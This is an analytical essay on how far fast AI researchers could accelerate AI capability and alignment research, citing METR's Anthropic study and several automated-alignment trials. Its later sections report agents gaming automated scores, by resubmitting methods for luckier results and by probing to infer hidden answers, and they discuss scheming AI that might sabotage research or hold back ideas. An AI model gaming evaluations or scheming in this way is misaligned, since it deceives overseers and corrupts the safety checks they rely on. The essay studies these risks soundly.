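AI research suits a fast mind because the work is digital and most experiments end in a score, but those experiments can take days or weeks to run. The size of the speed-up matters more here than in other fields because, if AI systems do the research, each improvement makes them better researchers, so a modest speed-up could grow.

### From an idea to a new model

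In most projects, a researcher has an idea for improving how models learn, writes the code, tests the change by training a small model with and without it, and analyses the results before deciding what to try next. After many rounds of this, the company combines the changes that worked and trains its next full-size model, which can take months.

Suppose one round takes ten days: one for the idea, two for the code, five for the experiment and two for the analysis. Thinking takes half the time, so *f* is 0.5. At 30 times human speed, a round takes a little over five days, just under twice as fast. If the company spends nine months on such rounds and three on the final training run, the year's work shrinks to just over seven and a half months, only about 1.6 times as fast.

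The main world-bound part of AI research is experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. Unlike a cell culture, an experiment on chips can go faster with more equipment. A run that takes 100 chips five days might take 500 chips one day. But both use 500 chip-days, so when every chip is busy, speeding up one experiment delays another. If a researcher thinks of ten times as many experiments, most of the extra ones will have to wait for chips.

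AI systems doing research would also need chips to run on. If a company moved a fifth of its experiment compute to running them, the ceiling on output in the CES formula would fall from 2 times today's level to 1.6 times, assuming equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5.

Companies can buy more chips, and the money for them has been growing quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. But factories and power equipment have long lead times, so more money can't quickly end a shortage that fast thinkers create within weeks.

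### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each person at their company. The copies had the same skills as the originals but thought 30 times faster, so the company could do 900 times as much thinking. In the scenario, computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had extra chips to run the copies.

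The researchers thought AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very uncertain. If the full 900-fold increase counted as speed, Amdahl's formula would give a thought-bound share of 0.50 for a 2-fold speed-up and 0.95 for a 20-fold one. Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of runs was already waiting for computing power.

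They disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from each experiment. One thought many people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that could think much more about its choices might run more of those and fewer of the rest. A third expected a large gain from avoiding subtle mistakes, such as realising only after an experiment that it had addressed the wrong question. The copies could also watch every run and stop the unpromising ones early.

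AI would probably speed up small experiments more than large ones. Writing the code usually takes most of the time in a small experiment, whereas a large one has to run for a long time, and researchers have usually fixed its bugs at a smaller scale first. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee suggested that training with human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. A team that tested it only on small models could have dropped a very useful idea.

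Some kinds of AI research need little compute for experiments. Researchers can improve a model's instructions, or the software that lets it use tools, without training a new model. They can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further for a special purpose. One interviewee said that skilled people are scarcer than chips for this work, so the copies could produce many more specialised models.

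Forethought found the five researchers through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. They also answered before AI agents could do much of the coding. Their answers are more useful for identifying what would slow the copies down than for choosing a number between two and 20.

### Companies with more or less time

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, develops the comparison with a slower OpenAI that came up in the AI 2027 dispute. It contrasts a normal AI company, which has a year to do its research, with two hypothetical companies that have the same total amount of computing. The first has only a week, with fewer and less able researchers, and would presumably achieve much less. The second has 50 years, with more and better researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland argue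 that anyone who thinks the loss of time and talent would badly hurt the first company should expect the extra time and talent to help the second.

The comparison is a strong objection to the view that only computing power matters. But as in that dispute, the gain could be much smaller than the loss. To have the same total computing, the company with 50 years must have a fiftieth as many chips at any moment. In the ten-day example, its researchers would still think for five days in each round, but the experiment would take 250 days instead of five. They would finish about 72 rounds in 50 years, compared with 36 in a normal company's single year, which is the same twofold gain that Amdahl's law gives.

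If they made each experiment 50 times smaller, it would again take five days, and they would have time for more than 1,800 rounds. Whether this helps depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models, which the interviewees were unsure about.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

The same uncertainty appears in the data. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how companies respond to prices. If the two inputs are easy to exchange, a fall in the price of computing power should make companies use much more of it per researcher:

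log(computing power per researcher) = constant + σ × log(researcher's wage / price of computing power)

Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity σ of about 2.6 when they count raw computing power, which means one input easily replaces the other. The estimate falls to about zero when they instead count how many experiments that computing power could run at the scale of the leading models.

An invented example shows how the same history can give both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 380 times as much of it per researcher. That gives an elasticity of 2.6. But suppose the leading models have also grown, so that an experiment at their scale needs 380 times as much computing power as before. Each of these experiments then costs 38 times as much relative to a wage. The elasticity is zero, because each researcher still runs the same number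 of them despite the higher price.

These estimates lead to very different forecasts. With equal weights in the CES formula, researchers who think 30 times faster would raise output about 12-fold at an elasticity of 2.6 and not at all at zero. The true elasticity is probably between the two, because some experiments have to be large and others don't. The estimates also rest on little data, from only four companies. During the same decade, researchers learned that larger models work better, which would have led companies to buy more chips even if prices had stayed the same.

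### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, argues that AI research could keep accelerating even if nobody added any chips. It examines two obstacles: a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. It concludes that both will probably slow progress, but that there are plausible workarounds.

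The main workaround is to develop better algorithms, so that experiments and training runs need less computing power. Training an image-recognition system to a given standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, one analysis found that efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the same chips can train nearly three times as many models of a given quality after a year.

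A company could use the same gains to shorten the final training run. If its algorithms became four times as efficient, it could use a factor of two to train a better model and the other factor of two to halve the training time. If the first run took four months and every later generation repeated this, the runs would take four months, two months, one month and so on, for a total of less than eight months. Researchers would have to find each new fourfold gain in half the time they had for the previous one.

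So far, companies have used much of their greater efficiency to build more capable models, and then had to test new ideas on those models. If an experiment is useful only at the scale of the latest model, as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate assumes, efficiency gains may leave the number of useful experiments unchanged.

### When the speed-up feeds itself

Recursive self-improvement, often shortened to RSI, means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. A simple model shows when this would make progress accelerate. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and *R* the amount of research effort. Then:

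growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort *R* rises in proportion to efficiency *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

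The ratio λ/β is roughly how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of research effort. Forethought concludes it is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

The need for experiments makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and the number of experiments can't grow. When software efficiency quadruples, research effort only doubles, so progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 2. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for thinking, the threshold falls back to 1. If the elasticity is below 1 and the number of experiments stays fixed, research effort eventually stops rising, and the acceleration ends whatever the value of λ/β.

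Researchers are still working out how strong this feedback is. METR's *Notes* describe a paper by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether that acceleration could sustain itself.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had almost no direct evidence from inside an AI company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and efficiency, and staff surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR published its report on 5 November, and the blog thezvi reprints long passages from it.

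METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

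Anthropic's estimates have been rising too. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

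Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion.

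The scores also cover only tasks that are easy to mark. METR has found elsewhere that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a common coding test, according to its list of research notes. A rise in scores may overstate the gain in useful work. Scores can also miss real progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't begun to rise much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

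METR saw no evidence that a lack of new algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if METR is right, experiment compute could still limit the pace of progress. A growing supply of chips might be enough to sustain twice the old rate of progress but not ten times that rate.

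Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

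Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it hadn't reached that point. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and that Anthropic says in the latest filing for its stock market listing that it has now crossed the threshold. The company bases this partly on what it expects from its next models.

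### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Faster progress at a company that uses AI may have causes other than the AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. At that share, a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9 would include 0.72 from AI and 0.18 from everything else.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The published evidence includes the timing of the acceleration, which began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher also told METR that people at the company had found very promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. The interviewees in 2024 had said that coding time limited small experiments, so you would expect AI to help there first. But METR thinks other causes probably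 also played a large role in late 2025, and you can't separate their effects from AI's by timing alone.

Growth in the compute used for experiments is one possible cause of the acceleration. In its published statement, METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. The economist Karthik Tadepalli has replied that growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and the extra chips alone would have raised it to 1.5, AI added only the remaining 0.4, or 44% of the acceleration.

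The result of a calculation like this depends on which cause you count first. Agents that can write and run many experiments speed up research more when they have more chips, so some of the gain needs both the agents and the chips. There is no single correct way to divide that gain between them.

Tadepalli seems to accept that Anthropic has sped up. Rodriguez reports that he checked the company's acceleration against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced.

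### A 12-fold gain for researchers and a 1.9-fold gain overall

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

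If thinking really went 12 times faster and research as a whole went 1.9 times faster, Amdahl's law would give the thought-bound share:

*f* = (1 − 1/1.9) / (1 − 1/12) = 0.52

About half of the time would then go to things that AI doesn't speed up, and even instant thinking could make research only 2.1 times as fast as before AI. Anthropic would already have most of the possible benefit.

But small changes in either figure change the conclusion a lot. For the overall gain, the table uses Ord's 1.4, METR's 1.9 and the top of METR's interval. For the individual gain, it uses the two staff figures and a much lower value of 3. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic's staff write to argue that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

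| Overall gain | *f* if individuals gain 3-fold | *f* if they gain 6-fold | *f* if they gain 12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 1.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 2.8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The maximum speed-up ranges from about 1.5 times at the top right to 28 times at the bottom left.

The 12-fold figure is the weaker of the two. According to Infobae, it comes from informal polls in the company's Slack chat, and METR considers it very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had said that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A Redwood Research post on the claimed fourfold gain from Mythos Preview calls it very unlikely that the model was as useful as making every employee four times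 faster.

The 1.9 doesn't measure research speed either, because part of the rise in scores comes from larger training runs, which were already growing before AI did much of the research. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from computing power and half from better software. If computing power still contributes 0.5, software's contribution must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 to bring the total to 1.9. Software research would then be 2.8 times as fast, and *f* would be 0.70 even with the 12-fold figure.

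The mix of work has probably changed too, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. Anthropic's researchers can now try ideas they would once have ignored, so many of the tasks they report finishing 12 times faster may be ones they wouldn't have done without AI. Those tasks have some value, but less than the ones they would have chosen anyway.

### Engineering without judgment

Most of the acceleration at Anthropic so far comes from AI that helps people rather than replacing them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform, but Claude hadn't reached full autonomy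 in any area Anthropic measured.

In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents took on whole research questions that human researchers had already studied. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this would happen, and newer models may do better. Still, the cases suggest that writing the code and running the experiments were no longer the hardest part of these projects.

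If agents can do the engineering but can't tell which results to trust, people have to review their work at human speed. Poor judgment also wastes chip time. Suppose an experiment takes a day and agents choose badly half the time. Making the agents ten times faster would fill the available chips sooner, but half of the runs would still be useless. A sped-up human-level AI would judge results about as well as a skilled researcher, so it would waste fewer runs than these agents, but it would still have to wait for the useful ones to finish.

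## How much could fast humanlike AI researchers speed up alignment research?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. It uses much the same code and chips as other AI research, so it has to wait for experiment compute too. Alignment researchers often also have to wait for someone to judge what indirect evidence means, which can take longer than producing the evidence. A test score can show whether a model's coding has improved, but researchers can't safely give a model real power to see how it would behave, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

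### Which kinds of alignment research are mostly thinking?

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work into experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making a particular system behave better. He groups test design with conceptual work because AI could plausibly automate the rest of experimental research first.

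The table uses a finer division. Nobody has measured these thought-bound shares, so the values of *f* are guesses. They also leave out the time other people need to assess the results.

| Kind of work | What it mainly waits for | Guess at *f* | Speed-up at *s* = 30 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual and mathematical work | Replies from colleagues | 0.95 | 12 | 20 |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internals | Runs on existing models | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
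| Designing evaluations, or tests of behaviour | Trial runs | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Training experiments | Training and testing runs | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Studies of more capable models | Models that don't exist yet | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As in other AI research, the share for training experiments depends on their size. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the example of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. If ordinary training produced scheming models, researchers might have to compare different ways of training a model from the start, which could quickly use a lot of computing power.

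The last row covers questions such as whether a safety method still works on a model that can tell when someone is testing it. Fast thinkers could plan such a study and rehearse it on weaker models, but they would still have to wait for the model. More capable models can also make a question easier to settle. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI were purely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test them.

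### What is lost when AI also does the review

Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days. The team thinks and writes code for 70 days, experiments run for 20, and a human reviewer checks the work for 10. If AI researchers do the thinking and coding at 30 times human speed, that part takes 2.3 days. The whole project then takes 32.3 days, which is 3.1 times as fast, and the human review takes up almost a third of that time. If an equally fast AI also does the review, the project takes 22.7 days, which is 4.4 times as fast as the original.

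Replacing human reviewers with AI reviewers speeds up the team further but removes an independent check. Suppose one study in ten has a serious error. A human reviewer catches 80% of these errors, while an AI reviewer that is a copy of the author shares most of the author's blind spots and catches only 30%. In the time a human team needs for ten studies, the fast team completes 31 with human review, letting through 0.6 flawed studies on average, or 44 with AI review, letting through 3.1. AI review therefore results in 42% more studies and five times as many undetected errors.

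As a compromise, people could review one study in five, chosen at random, and AI could review the rest. The average project would then take 24.6 days, which is still 4.1 times faster. Carlsmith suggests letting research continue while people check it, with people stepping in only if they find a problem. Research then doesn't wait for review, but the reviewers have to keep up. Someone who needs ten days per study can check the work of nine human teams, each finishing a study every 90 days, but of only two fast teams. If the reviewer falls behind, a fast team may base several more studies on an error before anyone finds it.

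### Soares on serial time

Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that some alignment research has to happen in a long sequence. He imagines that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which adding people can't shorten. If such an AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves only 24, too few to finish the 25-year pieces, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange.

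Soares uses this model to criticise researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying their work helps alignment even more. He thinks many people could observe an AI's behaviour in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial, as it was for Einstein with general relativity. He has also argued that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time, because each researcher tends to start a new line of research.

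A commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering can absorb many more people, as wartime projects have shown. Someone replied that this is true of engineering, but that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle.

If Soares is right, adding more minds would help much less than making them faster. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of pure thought would take ten months. But if a tenth of those 25 years went on experiments that faster thinking couldn't shorten, the work would take three years and three months, including two and a half years of experiments.

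A fast mind might also spend its 25 years on the wrong concepts. Soares thinks fields often build on subtly bad ideas until a new generation learns the material without becoming attached to the old way of seeing it. Fresh copies of an AI, without the memory of its earlier work, could serve as newcomers, though they would still share its training and so perhaps its bad ideas. Training a different model might help more, but that takes calendar time.

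Soares expects people to have a few years at most between the first human-level AI and the point where alignment has to work. That is very little time for human researchers, but a mind running at 30 times human speed could do 90 years of thinking in three years, enough for three of his 25-year pieces in a row. His conclusion therefore depends on whether AI can do original conceptual work, and whether people can trust that work, before AI becomes dangerous. Alignment researcher John Wentworth, in the discussion of Soares's post, expected people to build superintelligence before they understand its basic parts, unless theory advances first. If so, AI help would matter most in the conceptual work.

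### Trials in 2026

So far, researchers have mainly automated the experimental side of alignment research. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures with minimal human help. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias, and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules).

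In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (result − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result)

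If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one would get 80% right after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 75% closes three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for judging chat responses and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. However, the agents could invent new methods and have them scored as often as they liked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faster thinking.

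Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods at the scale of Anthropic's production models. It improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

The April trial also supports the earlier point that copies of one model tend to miss the same ideas. When the nine agents chose their own directions, most soon settled on the same few. They improved faster and got further when each started with a different direction.

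### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The largest trial followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. The blog version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

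For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. They could continue for up to 48 hours. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

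The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most gains held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 people, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people.

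Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could correct their mistakes. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck raises it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. An agent whose idea fell short in this way could have adjusted its method and tried again. The result is better evidence of the value of many quick experiments than of who has better ideas.

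Even instant thinking could have sped the agents up only about threefold, because they would still have had to wait for experiments. Five agents working for 48 hours have 240 hours between them, or at most about 1.6 hours for each of the 150 methods, and training takes half an hour of that. Including scoring time makes the possible speedup smaller.

In another 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea but did no better than in 30 runs without one. In April, Clark (2026) had described choosing research directions as the only meaningful role left to people in the earlier trial (*Import AI 454*). On benchmarks like these, agents may no longer need that help either. But people still chose the failures and the benchmarks, and in the studies by Kirgis and colleagues, agents given a whole research question to answer reached conclusions that experts rejected.

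Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set raised the early version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the 65% came from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was trying to improve the score on, and that audit covers only the ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the extensive further training that a released model goes through.

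### Results that are hard to judge

These trials were possible because a program could score the results, but the agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In the April trial, some agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

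Much alignment research has no score for an AI to cheat on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are mainly concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much a test on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. An AI trained on people's faulty judgements will learn to make the mistakes they don't notice.

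Combining many studies is another difficult task. Suppose the chance that a new model is scheming is 50% before any research, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the papers provide no evidence about scheming if it is. If the results don't help show whether the assumption is right, the chance of scheming is still about 10%. Ten more papers of the same kind would hardly change it. A fast researcher would do better to test the assumption, though someone has to notice it first.

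Other sciences make such mistakes too. In the 19th century most physicists believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment research, people might release a dangerous AI before anyone finds and corrects such a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about strange errors that no human would make and arguments that no human can follow. Both are less likely from a sped-up human-level AI that reasons as people do. But it would still produce a large volume of work, and reviewers under pressure to get through it quickly would miss more errors. As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Another AI could test each of these summaries by using it to predict the original conclusions.

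### Is it still worth automating?

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, has proposed building an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is already moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They see the same difficulty as Bowkis and colleagues but are much more optimistic about progress.

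Carlsmith supports a plan like Leike's. He argues that an AI of this kind is no harder to align than a superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence without AI help, they could do it sooner by building the more modest AI first and using its help. He would start with experimental alignment research, which he thinks people can judge about as well as they judge biology or physics. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to check conceptual work, such as breaking an argument into smaller claims or having AIs debate it.

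Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual work itself, because people can often judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose judgement a humanlike AI should match. A scheming AI would make the problem worse, since it might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. He would trust such an AI mainly with work that people can check thoroughly.

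Lermen (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, he argues that oversight breaks down as automated research grows, and that this could lead to a failure people can't recover from.

### Does the same speed help capability research more?

Many alignment tasks resemble ordinary machine-learning engineering, as *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out, so tools built for one kind of research often help the other. On speed alone, alignment could gain more than AI research. In the earlier examples, thinking at 30 times human speed made a ten-day round of AI research 1.9 times faster when half the time was spent thinking. It made the alignment project with human review 3.1 times faster because a larger share of that project was thinking.

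Slow checking could reverse this. If the review took 50 days instead of 10, thinking would fill only half of the 140-day project and the two gains would be equal. If the review took even longer, capability research would gain more. Capability researchers can usually see whether a score has gone up, and a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that they eventually learn from revenue whether their work was useful. They can also recover from most failures and try again. Carlsmith replies in part that cheating and flattery by AI also harm capability research, so companies have a strong commercial reason to solve those problems. The solutions could still come too late for alignment.

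Chen and colleagues have a related worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even with equally good researchers. Their agents could try many ideas because each run took only half an hour. But some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see a rare failure.

Even if alignment and capability research sped up equally, there would be less time for anything that can't go faster. Suppose that, at human speed, alignment research needs eight years and capability research would produce a dangerous AI in ten, which leaves two years to spare. If both go four times faster, they take 2 and 2.5 years, which leaves six months for outside reviews, new laws or a change of plan. If alignment research goes only three times faster while capability research still goes four times faster, alignment research finishes two months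 after the dangerous AI is built.

### What extra calendar time would buy

Once fast AI researchers exist, a year's delay in building more capable AI would allow much more of some kinds of work than others. A single AI researcher thinking at 30 times human speed could do 30 years of thinking in that year. If a project alternates between a one-day experiment and thinking that takes a human four days, a human could complete 73 rounds in the year and the AI 322. If each experiment is a three-month training run, both could do only four in sequence. A human reviewer who spends ten days on each study could check 36 in the year.

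The same year of delay would produce much less conceptual work if it came before fast researchers existed, but people could use it to train reviewers and develop better evaluations. Carlsmith thinks slowing capability research would remain extremely important even after people had automated alignment research, because rushing through safety work while AI improves rapidly is very dangerous.

A complete halt would also postpone the studies in the table's last row, because the models they need would not exist. Developers could instead leave longer gaps between models, which would give researchers more time to study each one and let reviewers catch up before the next arrived.
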